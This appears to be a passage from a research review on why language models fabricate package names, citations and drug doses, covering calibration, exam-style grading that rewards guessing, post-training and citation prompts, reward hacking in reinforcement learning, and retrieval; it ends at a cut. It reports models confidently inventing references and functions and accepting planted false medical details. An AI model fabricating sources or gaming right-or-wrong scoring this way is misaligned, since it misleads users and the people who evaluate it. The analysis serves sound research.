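A user could get a useful warning from GPT-5's stated confidence but almost none from Mistral's. When GPT-5's answers were grouped by confidence, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was only 4 percentage points, so its good average doesn't come from large overconfidence and underconfidence cancelling out.

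Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the prompts, such as a note that some clinical details might be missing. Confidence hardly changed, which they count as a failure. But the questions were the same and accuracy hardly changed either, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should have stayed about the same.

In their other, more worrying experiment, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19.2% of the time and GPT-4o 38.2%, and the models otherwise picked a wrong answer. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69.1%, which is still far too high. The experiment is flawed because the questions contained as much information as before, so a model that could supply the missing answer might reasonably have rejected the new option too. "None of these" would have been a better replacement.

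In this experiment, confidence also depended heavily on the measure. LLaMA-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97.0%, but the average probability of the option it chose was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from an even split between four options. That low figure may partly reflect how the team extracted the probabilities. For Mistral-7B, the two averages were 99.8% and 65.7%, while for GPT-4o they were nearly equal. Whether LLaMA's errors look like firm beliefs or guesses therefore depends on which measure is used.

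*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that larger models were generally more accurate but no less overconfident.

Exam questions are also an imperfect way to study wrong doses. The model chooses from a short list, so it can't invent a drug or a number. These tests also don't show whether it would make the same error again. The repeated runs by Hambrick and colleagues are closer to the opening example. The chatbots' doses varied widely between runs, which looks much more like guessing than a fixed false belief.

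### Guessing or false belief?

In each area, some errors change when the model is asked again and others recur, but the studies don't allow a fair comparison of how common each kind is. Spracklen and colleagues repeated the request that had produced an invented package, while Agrawal and colleagues took an invented title and asked the model who wrote it. A model might produce the same false title ten times but name different authors each time, so it would look consistent in the first test and inconsistent in the second. To match the package test, researchers would have to repeat the request for references and count how often each invented title came back.

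The number of plausible answers also matters. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday can spread its guesses over 365 dates. For a function that loads JSONL files, `read_jsonl` may be such an obvious guess that the model gives it 90% of the probability. Ten sampled answers would then all be `read_jsonl` about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), even though the model had never learned that the function exists. Low confidence would therefore be a better sign of an invented birthday than of an invented function.

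Different levels of confidence are therefore weak evidence of different causes, and similar calibration would also be weak evidence of a shared cause. Suppose that when a model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time in both code and medicine. The errors in code could still come from naming patterns and those in medicine from outdated guidelines. Kalai and colleagues also argue that ordinary training tends to make a base model calibrated in a broad sense whatever the subject, so similar calibration is to be expected even if the errors have nothing else in common.

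### How post-training changes the picture

Post-training can change a model's confidence without changing what it knows. In general-knowledge tests by Simhi and colleagues, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors on facts it knew had a token probability of 0.5 or more. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of such errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. A detector that worked on the base model could therefore miss many of the instruction-trained model's errors.

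Training a model to abstain can also raise the share of its remaining errors that are confident. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 70 with low confidence and 30 with high confidence. If it learns to decline 60 of the questions it got wrong with low confidence, 40 errors remain, and three-quarters of them are confident. The model now makes fewer errors, but the causes of the remaining ones haven't changed.

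Post-training may treat the three areas differently, which matters when comparing a model's confidence across them. Developers can run a program automatically to see whether it works, but checking a dose usually takes a specialist. If a model seems more confident about false package names than about false doses, the difference may come from how its developers trained it on each subject.

To separate these effects, researchers would need to measure confidence in the base and finished versions of one model, using the same test in all three areas. Outside researchers can't do this for many commercial models. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not even obtain GPT-5's token probabilities, so the evidence for its good calibration comes entirely from the confidence numbers it stated, and post-training may have shaped those too.

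## Are models trained and prompted into fabricating?

Post-training can change how confident a model sounds, and it can also teach the model to answer when it should abstain. A prompt can strengthen that tendency. A habit of always answering could affect code, citations and medicine alike, because it doesn't depend on which facts the model has stored.

The evidence is strongest for citations. When a prompt asks for sources, post-trained models give false ones about twice as often, whether the subject is law, science or medicine. Chatbots also often explain invented diseases that a user mentions, though a one-line warning makes this much rarer. There is less evidence on code. It is also unclear how much of the pressure to fabricate comes from rewards in training and how much from models doing what the prompt asks.

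### How ordinary tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication survives post-training because most tests of language models are marked like exams that penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such marking, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong.

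| Marking | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong answers | 60 | 64 |
| One point off for each wrong answer | 60 | 28 |
| Three points off for each wrong answer | 60 | −44 |

With no penalty, the guessing model comes out ahead despite its 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

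$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only if *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2 points. The index in AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, amounts to a threshold of 50%.

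Few of the best-known tests give credit for "I don't know". Of ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for that answer. These include SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions may lead a grader to score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

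The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only what a developer would gain on these tests from a model that guesses, not how much of any model's fabrication comes from that incentive.

I also doubt that the pressure to guess is the same in all three areas. SWE-bench runs the model's code, so a call to an invented function will usually fail and get no credit. But an invented reference can get full marks from any grader who doesn't look it up. Medical answers probably fall somewhere in between, depending on whether the grader is a specialist.

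### Asking for citations

Naboulsi studied whether training and prompts encourage models to produce false citations, and registered the predictions and analysis before questioning the models. The test in which Naboulsi's general truth probe failed to recognise false citations was part of this larger study.

The study used 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions called for well-known work, 100 for real but obscure work with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 for work that does not exist, so any citation given in answer to these last 100 is false.

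The models were Tülu 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each had four checkpoints, or versions saved at successive stages of training: the base model, the model after training on example answers, the model after training on preferences, and the final release. These twelve checkpoints answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one false citation, so an answer with no citations counted as honest.

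Naboulsi later added the base and final versions of Qwen2.5-72B and another post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a false citation.

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt (%) | Prompt asking for citations (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original twelve | 9.0 | 0.8 | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, original twelve | 34.2 | 73.7 | +39.5 |
| Base, all fifteen | 11.9 | 10.1 | −1.8 |
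| Post-trained, all fifteen | 35.2 | 74.9 | +39.8 |

Asking for citations therefore raised fabrication in post-trained models, relative to base models, by 47.8 points across twelve checkpoints and 41.5 across fifteen. The effect was similar in each subject. Across twelve checkpoints, it was 48.5 points in science, 48.9 in medicine and 42.5 in law. Across fifteen, it ranged from 38.4 to 41.4 points.

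The original base models mostly ignored the request, so the fall in their rate doesn't mean that they were more careful. Across all the prompts, the OLMo base model gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release. The Qwen base model, which does cite, behaved much like a post-trained one, and its rate of false citations rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The rise of about 40 points in post-trained models is therefore a more reliable result than the gap between them and base models.

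Requesting citations might also produce longer answers, which have more room for false references. To check this, Naboulsi tested a prompt that requested a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. On the original twelve checkpoints, post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of those answers, 28.4 points less than when citations were requested. Under the checking procedure Naboulsi originally registered, which accepted database matches that were often wrong, the difference was 12.6 points. Length therefore explains some of the rise but not most of it.

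The remaining prompt told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Under this prompt, 31.9% of the answers had any citation, compared with 67.7% under the neutral prompt. So these models leave out citations more often when the prompt makes that acceptable.

### What post-training adds

According to Naboulsi's summary, post-training raised fabrication "across the board, 4.8% to 56.7%". Those figures are estimates for questions about obscure real work, comparing base models with final releases. On fifteen checkpoints, the rate rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Fabrication also rose steeply on questions about well-known work and on questions about nonexistent work.

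Most of the increase came at the first stage of post-training, when the models were trained on example answers. The odds of a false citation were 10 times those of the base models after this stage, rose to 17 times after training on preferences, and stayed there in the final releases. If rewards for pleasing answers were the main cause, I would expect the later stages to add more. The models may instead have learned from the examples to include references, without learning to check whether they can supply real ones.

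Naboulsi's main prediction about training also failed. If training had rewarded fabrication, the fabrication rate should climb most steeply for obscure work, where Naboulsi thought the incentive to fabricate was strongest. If missing knowledge were the whole explanation, the model should treat obscure and nonexistent work alike, because it is unlikely to recall the right reference for obscure work and cannot recall one for work that doesn't exist.

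On twelve checkpoints, the rise in false citations with post-training was not significantly steeper for obscure work than for well-known work, and on fifteen it was slightly less steep. The test on twelve had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so its result is weak evidence. The test on fifteen had an 83% chance, so its result is reasonable evidence that post-training raises false citations generally rather than especially for obscure work.

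### Rewards or obedience?

Naboulsi asked whether false citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a substitute for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven", and concedes that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results. A model that does what users ask but can't check its references will invent some whenever a user asks for sources, even if training never rewarded false ones. The study compares finished checkpoints and never changes the reward, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

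Naboulsi's experiment shows that a grader that doesn't check whether citations are real would favour the models that fabricate more. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, with no information about whether the works exist. It scored the final OLMo model's answers higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, that share fell to 51.6%, close to chance, so the higher scores came from the number of references and not from how convincing they looked.

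The number of citations also accounts for part of the prompt's effect. Across fifteen checkpoints, asking for citations raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models, but only 2.28 times as much after adjusting for the number of citations. The adjustment is hard to interpret because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a false one.

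The percentages are rough. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, about a fifth of the citations that the checking system flagged as fabricated were real, and the system missed about a fifth of the fabricated ones. No second person checked the labels. The models tested were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and none were commercial.

The study's main limitation on the question of a shared cause is that it varies the subject but always measures citations. The medical questions test whether a model invents a paper about a treatment, not whether it gets the treatment wrong. The similar results in law, science and medicine are good evidence that the pressure to cite works the same way whatever the subject, but they provide little evidence about wrong doses or invented code functions.

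### Invented details in medical cases

Mahmud Omar and other researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital and medical school, created a similar pressure in medicine by putting a false detail in the question. They wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, chatbots routinely gave confident explanations of conditions and treatments that don't exist.

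Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that, across 300 cases, six models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail between 50% and 82.7% of the time. Answers that questioned or omitted the detail, or expressed uncertainty, did not count as fabrications.

The team then added a line to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate. The average error rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. Reducing the randomness in the models' choice of words made no real difference, so that randomness was not the main cause of the errors.

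*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on an invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding a warning to the prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

A warning adds no medical knowledge, so missing knowledge can't fully explain why GPT-5 accepted these details when it wasn't warned. It probably had some sign that they were unfamiliar but did not act on it, much as some models in Brzezinka's tests recognised invented names but answered anyway. However, a model could accept few invented details simply by questioning every unfamiliar term, including the names of real but rare diseases. Cases built around such diseases would show whether the warning helps a model tell real terms from invented ones or only makes it question more terms.

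The prompt changed the rate by tens of percentage points here, as it did in Naboulsi's study. But the errors differ, because Omar's models accepted a false name that the user supplied, whereas Naboulsi's models usually had to make up the false reference themselves. Over-compliance, which Gao and colleagues associate with H-neurons, could produce both errors, but neither study looked for those neurons. Giving a wrong dose of meropenem for a toddler on dialysis differs from both, because the question contained no false detail to accept.

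Other work suggests that models accept false medical claims in more realistic settings too. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts and found that they could repeat false claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or in health discussions on social media. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* attributes models' errors on simple drug safety questions to putting helpfulness ahead of critical thinking. That explanation is very close to Naboulsi's point about obedience.

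False citations in a prompt can have a similar effect outside medicine. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) gave three models false statements about popular culture, history and science, with and without a made-up source. One example is "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998." GPT-4o-mini's rate of false answers rose from 24% without a source to 64% with a randomly chosen one. Mistral-7B's rose from 35% to 53%, and Falcon-7B's from 62% to 78%.

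These figures probably overstate how often the source persuaded a model. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers without web access, and Mao and colleagues found it only 75.2% accurate on another test. It also tended to mark an answer as false if the source looked implausible. Some of the increase may therefore come from models repeating an odd source without accepting the claim. This could also explain why random sources raised the rates more than on-topic ones.

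### Asking for functions

A programmer can create the same pressure by asking a model to use "the dedicated pandas function for JSONL files". Pandas has no such function, so a good answer would have to reject the request and suggest `read_json`. A model that complies might well invent a function called `read_jsonl`.

*A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test in which models had to recommend functions from a particular package. The package did not contain 84.1% of the functions MagiCoder recommended, 82.9% of DeepSeek Coder's and 58.1% of ChatGPT's. Most of the errors were invented names. These rates are too old to describe current models, but they show that asking for a list of functions can lead models to invent some, just as asking for a list of papers can.

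The study did not ask for functions from made-up packages, so it has no equivalent of Naboulsi's unanswerable questions or Omar's invented diseases. Nor did it compare a request for functions with a neutral prompt. Missing knowledge alone could therefore explain the high rates, without any pressure to answer.

In the same paper, when models were asked to write an example that used a given function, between 5.4% and 20.7% of the examples left it out. This fits poorly with the idea that models are simply too obedient, because a model that put obedience above everything else should have included the function.

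An experiment closer to Naboulsi's would give base and post-trained versions of one model the same programming tasks, with and without an instruction to use a specialised library. Some tasks would have a suitable library and others would not. If the instruction increased invented code mainly in the post-trained versions, the pressure to answer would be a shared cause of invented code and invented citations. The effect might be smaller in code, though, if the developers had run the model's programs during training and rewarded only those that worked.

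### Does training for reasoning make fabrication worse?

Developers now train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so training itself uses the right-or-wrong marking that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

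*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested how reinforcement training affects refusals, using maths problems that are unanswerable because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement training could reduce refusals by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, the models largely recovered their ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This is more direct evidence about training than a comparison of finished models, because the study changed the training data and observed the result. But the error it measured, answering an unanswerable problem, is different from misremembering a fact.

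In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that rewarding a model for a correct final answer can also reinforce false statements it made earlier in the same attempt. In their illustration, a model asked about Mount Everest first places it in Arizona, then corrects itself and gives the right final answer. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so training makes the false statement about Arizona more likely too.

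Researchers trained six open models on trivia and on questions about stories, and collected false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer. They made each false statement one of four options in a multiple-choice question, and compared how often the model chose it before and after training. The share rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, but by only 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set.

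Correcting an error in the reasoning made almost no difference. On trivia, models learned false statements they had corrected nearly as well as those they had not, with a gap of at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions. Models also became 7.23% less likely to abstain on the false facts that training had rewarded.

The increase is small for any single fact, and a model that chooses a false statement from a list wouldn't necessarily produce it unprompted. But between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact. The same thing could happen in code, though Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test this. If a model mentions `read_jsonl` in its reasoning, rejects it and then writes a working program, rewarding the program would also reinforce the invented name.

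Other evidence is more favourable to reasoning training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained both on examples and with reinforcement learning may fabricate less, while models trained with only one of these tend to fabricate more, though it describes the question as disputed. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that such training can also help when it rewards efficient reasoning rather than accuracy alone.

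The studies may disagree partly because they started with different models. Naboulsi's fully trained models fabricated far more than their base versions, but most of those base versions hardly cited anything. A study starting with a model that already answers every question could find that the same training reduces errors.

*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) separates the stages more clearly and also changes what the reward measures. It followed one line of models and calculated the share of fabricated claims in their reasoning.

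| Version | Fabricated claims (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34.7 |
| After training on chemistry examples | 22.1 |
| After reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer | 22.6 |
| After reinforcement learning that also checks claims in the reasoning | 4.3 |

Rewarding only the answer left the fabrication rate almost unchanged, while checking the claims cut it by about four-fifths. The models' reasoning did not get shorter, so they were not avoiding errors just by writing less. Naboulsi's study did not include this kind of change to the reward. The result suggests that fabrication depends more on what the reward checks than on whether training uses rewards.

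## What does looking things up fix, and what does it leave?

A warning in the prompt can make a model more careful, but it can't supply information about which papers or functions exist, as retrieval can. Web search cut faulty references to research papers by about four-fifths in two leading models from late 2025. The models' claims still often went beyond what was in the cited sources, and search helped one of the models with code but not the other.

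Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain many inventions in both code and citations. It explains a smaller share of the errors that remain after a search, and the results show no clear division between code, citations and medicine.

### Adding a source and counting what disappears

The basic experiment is to ask the same model the same questions with and without a source, and check which errors disappear when it has the source. Suppose a model writes `pandas.read_jsonl` from memory but gives the right call after reading the pandas documentation. It probably didn't know the right call. If it still writes `read_jsonl`, missing knowledge can't be the reason, because the answer was in the prompt.

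The first inference is weaker than it looks, because a document can also help a model recall a fact it already has, as the scientists' profiles apparently did for Claude in Hu and colleagues' test.

The second inference holds only if the model received the right document. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) examined legal research tools that combine a language model with a legal database. It points out that an error can enter at any step, from finding the documents to writing the answer. An error that remains after a search may therefore come from a poor search or from the model misreading or ignoring a good source. Experiments that put the right document in the prompt rule out a poor search, so they are better evidence about causes than experiments that only switch search on.

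### Documentation for cloud functions

Jain and colleagues ran a well-controlled experiment of this kind with their cloud-service tasks. The model first drafted a function call. A search program used the draft to look up documentation and added what it found to the prompt, and the model then tried again.

In one version, the search always found the right function. The table shows how often StarCoder2-3B, a small base model, then wrote a valid call.

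| Information added to the prompt | Valid calls (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.8 |
| The function's name | 52.7 |
| A description of the function | 53.2 |
| The name and a list of its settings | 86.8 |
| The full documentation | 88.8 |

Giving the model the full documentation removed about four-fifths of the failures, so most failures probably came from something the model hadn't learned. Giving it only the right name removed less than a fifth, and it still failed on nearly half the tasks, presumably because it often hadn't learned the settings either. About 11% of calls still failed with the full documentation, and missing knowledge is a poor explanation for those.

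A real search sometimes finds the wrong page, so Jain and colleagues tested larger models with a search that found the right function only half the time.

| GPT-4o's valid calls (%) | Common functions | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |
| Documentation every time | 54.6 | 53.3 | 47.9 |
| Documentation only when needed | 94.2 | 82.0 | 55.4 |

When GPT-4o got documentation every time, it scored close to 50% in all three groups, which is about how often it received the right page. The gap between common and rare functions shrank from 55 points to 7 once GPT-4o relied on the page, which is good evidence that the gap came from its stored knowledge.

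But that reliance also caused many errors. If GPT-4o wrote a valid call nearly every time it had the right page for a common function, it can have managed only one or two in ten with the wrong page. It got 94% of these calls right from memory, so missing knowledge can't explain the new errors. GPT-4o may instead have been following an instruction, because the added text began "Use the following API information as reference". StarCoder2-15B, a base model not tuned to follow instructions, lost 19 points on common functions, compared with 39 for GPT-4o. That fits this explanation, although the two models differ in many other ways.

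In the last row, GPT-4o received documentation only if its draft named a nonexistent function or if the model gave any part of the name a probability below 0.8. Under this rule, the system looked up 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones, and scores rose in every group. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at ignoring an irrelevant page.

### The same search, opposite results

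In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed in the first three areas and, for coding, the percentage of responses that contained an invented item.

| Area | GPT-5.2, reasoning on: search off | Search on | Claude Opus 4.5: search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
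| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

GPT-5.2's and Opus's results differ on whether missing knowledge matters most in code. Search halved GPT-5.2's coding rate but cut its research and medical rates by only about a third, which might suggest that it does. Search cut Opus's research and medical rates by about two-thirds but didn't reduce its coding rate at all, which suggests the reverse.

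Both models got the same opening questions, so the difference between code and medicine probably doesn't fully explain these results, although the follow-up questions differed. The effect of search access also depends on what the model already knows, whether it decides to search, what its search tool finds and how it uses the results. Both models ran with their companies' default search settings, and Opus may have searched less often while coding.

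Chance may also explain some of the differences. The rise in Opus's coding rate is about 20 of 600 responses. Most of it comes from one programming language, Elixir, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%, while in R it stayed at 30.0%. GPT-5.2's improvement is too large to be chance and appears in all four languages. The safest reading is that search helped GPT-5.2 with code and made no clear difference to Opus.

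With search on, Opus's rates were between 29% and 33% in all four areas. The coding rate counts responses and the other rates count claims, so the similarity doesn't show a common core of errors that search can't fix.

Search helped least in law, where GPT-5.2 did no better with it. This may be because court decisions are harder to find through an ordinary web search than medical guidelines. Access to a legal database may not be enough either. Fan and colleagues took 200 of their 250 legal questions from Magesh and colleagues, who had used them to test research tools that already have such access.

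### Real sources that don't support the claim

On the research questions, search reduced reference failures to similar levels in both models, but it reduced content failures much more for Opus than for GPT-5.2. Reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

Many claims fail in both ways, because a nonexistent paper can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from all failures leaves the claims whose cited source is real but doesn't support them.

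| Model | Source missing or misidentified (%) | Real source, unsupported claim (%) | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, search off | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2, search on | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Opus 4.5, search off | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Opus 4.5, search on | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the faulty references but left the share of unsupported claims about real sources almost unchanged. The unsupported claims may not be the same ones, since the model writes a new answer each time. A claim that cited an invented paper without search may now cite a real one that doesn't support it.

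Search halved that share for Opus. Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources probably explains the difference between the models. Claude cites more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often finds research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models can't open directly from a search result, so GPT-5.2 may often cite a paper after seeing little more than its title and abstract.

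If so, many of the errors that remain after a search still come from missing knowledge rather than from misreading. The model has found the right paper but doesn't know the details, so it makes them up.

Search works much better for short questions with one answer than for long answers with citations. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5, with reasoning and search, gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, and that about 3% of the test's answers are probably wrong, which leaves very few errors to fix. One web page may well contain the whole answer to a short question, whereas a long answer with citations needs many details from several documents.

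### Writing out a reference after finding it

A model with search still writes each reference token by token, and it can get details wrong even when it has found the paper. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models the titles and first authors of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each model could search the web and had to write a complete reference in BibTeX, a format with a separate field for each detail, such as the year or the page numbers.

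The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were free of errors. Most of the wrong fields were blank. The models invented 1.8% of all fields and took another 1.0% from a different paper, so most of the errors were not fabrications.

| Model, search on | Highly cited papers (% of fields correct) | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 81.4 | 56.9 |
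| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4 | 77.8 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1 | 86.8 | 83.4 |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on stored knowledge even when they search. They think a model often finds the right paper and then reconstructs its details from memory instead of copying them.

This may be true, but the results don't establish it. On AI papers, GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for 2025 and 34.6% for 2026. Its stored knowledge ends in October 2024, so it had learned about none of these papers, and the drop must have another cause. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute it to the time search engines take to index new papers. The same delay could explain much of the fall from highly cited papers to recent ones. Gemini, which uses Google Search, lost only about 10 points between those two groups, so the other models may mainly have needed a better search tool. Rao and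 Callison-Burch acknowledge that the companies' search tools also don't show whether a model copied a field or recalled it.

Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% for highly cited papers to 41.4% for recent ones. For authors, it fell from 97.3% to 79.8%. Niimi found a similar order without search, with page numbers unreliable even for famous papers. Search results, like ordinary text, tend to mention a paper's authors more than its page numbers, so we would expect this pattern whether the models recalled the details or read them there.

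The study never switched search off, but GPT-5 skipped it for 49 papers, 48 of them highly cited. It got 85.1% of their fields right, compared with 91.7% for highly cited papers overall. It may have relied on memory a little too often, though 49 papers is a small sample.

Rao and Callison-Burch also had the models revise their references using each paper's record from a database service. The share of references without errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. A user might see a smaller gain, because the researchers looked papers up by their known web addresses or identifiers, and the same service had supplied much of the answer key.

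The models don't always find the right source. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues found that locating the relevant reports was the weakest step in answering questions about the news. Errors that remain after a search may therefore have different causes in different tasks, even if the same model makes them.

### Invented web addresses

Models with search also cite web pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the addresses cited by ten models and research tools. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't lead to a page and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of these pages probably never existed, although some may be real pages that the archive missed.

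Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 13.3%, in its deep research mode, which runs many searches to write a long report. Its rate with ordinary search was 4.8%. OpenAI's deep research tool had a rate of only 3.5%, so more searching doesn't always lead to more invention.

Four other OpenAI models each cited only about 300 to 400 addresses, and none of their dead links had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues say this would be consistent with models generating addresses without basing them on search results, but they couldn't inspect the companies' systems.

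Two invented identifiers can look alike and have different causes. If a model had the right address in its search results and wrote a different one, the error would resemble an undefined variable in a program, because the model already had the information it needed. The model that made up the DOI in the invented *Annual Review* reference had no real address to copy.

### Supported answers and correct answers

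In medicine, too, a model with search can cite real sources and still make claims they don't support. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 with search invented no web addresses, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that none of its sources supported. This is less alarming than it sounds, because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If an answer makes ten statements, each with an independent 94% chance of being supported, all ten will be supported only 54% of the time.

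Newer models still have trouble with medical sources. Rao and colleagues tested three models on questions from 32 fields. In medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate in mathematics was 4.0%. These figures include real pages that have since gone offline, so they don't show how often the models invented links.

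A supported answer can also be false. Magesh and colleagues therefore separate correctness from groundedness, which is whether the sources support the answer. If a model gives the right meropenem dose for a toddler on dialysis but cites a guideline for adults, the answer is correct but not grounded. If it accurately copies an outdated dose from an old guideline, the answer is grounded but wrong.

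HalluHard's medical score and the GPT-4 test both measure whether cited sources support a model's claims. The fall in Opus's medical rate from 85.6% to 29.2% shows that search made its medical citations much better, but it doesn't show that search prevented wrong doses. To show that, specialists would need to mark the same model's drug advice with search on and off. Huang and colleagues' test of medication advice can't provide this comparison because every chatbot in it had internet access.

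Search may also help less with the meropenem question than with the other two opening examples. The pandas documentation lists the real functions, and a journal's website lists its papers. To work out the toddler's dose, a model would need to find and weigh several sources, as the specialists did, so it could still get the dose wrong after a good search.

### One remedy for several causes

Even if retrieval removed every invented function, invented paper and wrong dose, the three failures wouldn't necessarily share a cause. Suppose three models all write `read_jsonl`. One never learned how pandas loads JSONL files. Another learned the right call but followed the pattern of `read_csv`. The third copied the name from a faulty tutorial in its training text. The same page of documentation could correct all three, because it supplies the right call whatever caused the error.

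Unequal results don't prove separate causes either. Search halved GPT-5.2's error rate on coding and left Opus's about the same, although the subject and the opening questions were identical. If search affected code and medicine unequally within one model, the reason could be the search tool or the available documents rather than the origin of the errors.

The results support a shared cause in the training statistics for part of the problem. Documentation nearly closed the gap between common and rare functions, and search removed most reference failures in both models tested in HalluHard. In both cases, the model probably lacked a fact that the source supplied. No comparable result exists for doses.

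Researchers could learn more from errors that remain when the prompt contains the right passage. They would first need to ask one model for a function's settings, a paper's authors and a drug's dose without any passage, to separate facts the model lacks from facts it fails to use. They could then repeat the questions with the exact passage needed for each, and again with an irrelevant passage of the same length. If similar shares of errors remained in all three areas, and irrelevant passages misled the model about equally often, the areas might well share a weakness in how the model uses text in its prompt. That weakness would be a shared cause in the model's internal computation, and it could exist even if the gaps in what the model knows about code, citations and medicine had quite different origins.

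## Which fixes carry over from one area to another?

Besides giving a model sources, developers can train it to abstain more readily, retrain it on correct examples, change how the software picks tokens, or check the output before use. These fixes act at different levels, so each tests for a different kind of shared cause.

Training a model to abstain carries over well between sets of general-knowledge questions, but less reliably beyond them. Nobody seems to have trained a model to abstain in code, citations or medicine and then tested it in one of the other two. The nearest thing to such a test applied methods designed for factual text to the problem of invented package names, with mixed results.

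### Rewarding "I don't know"

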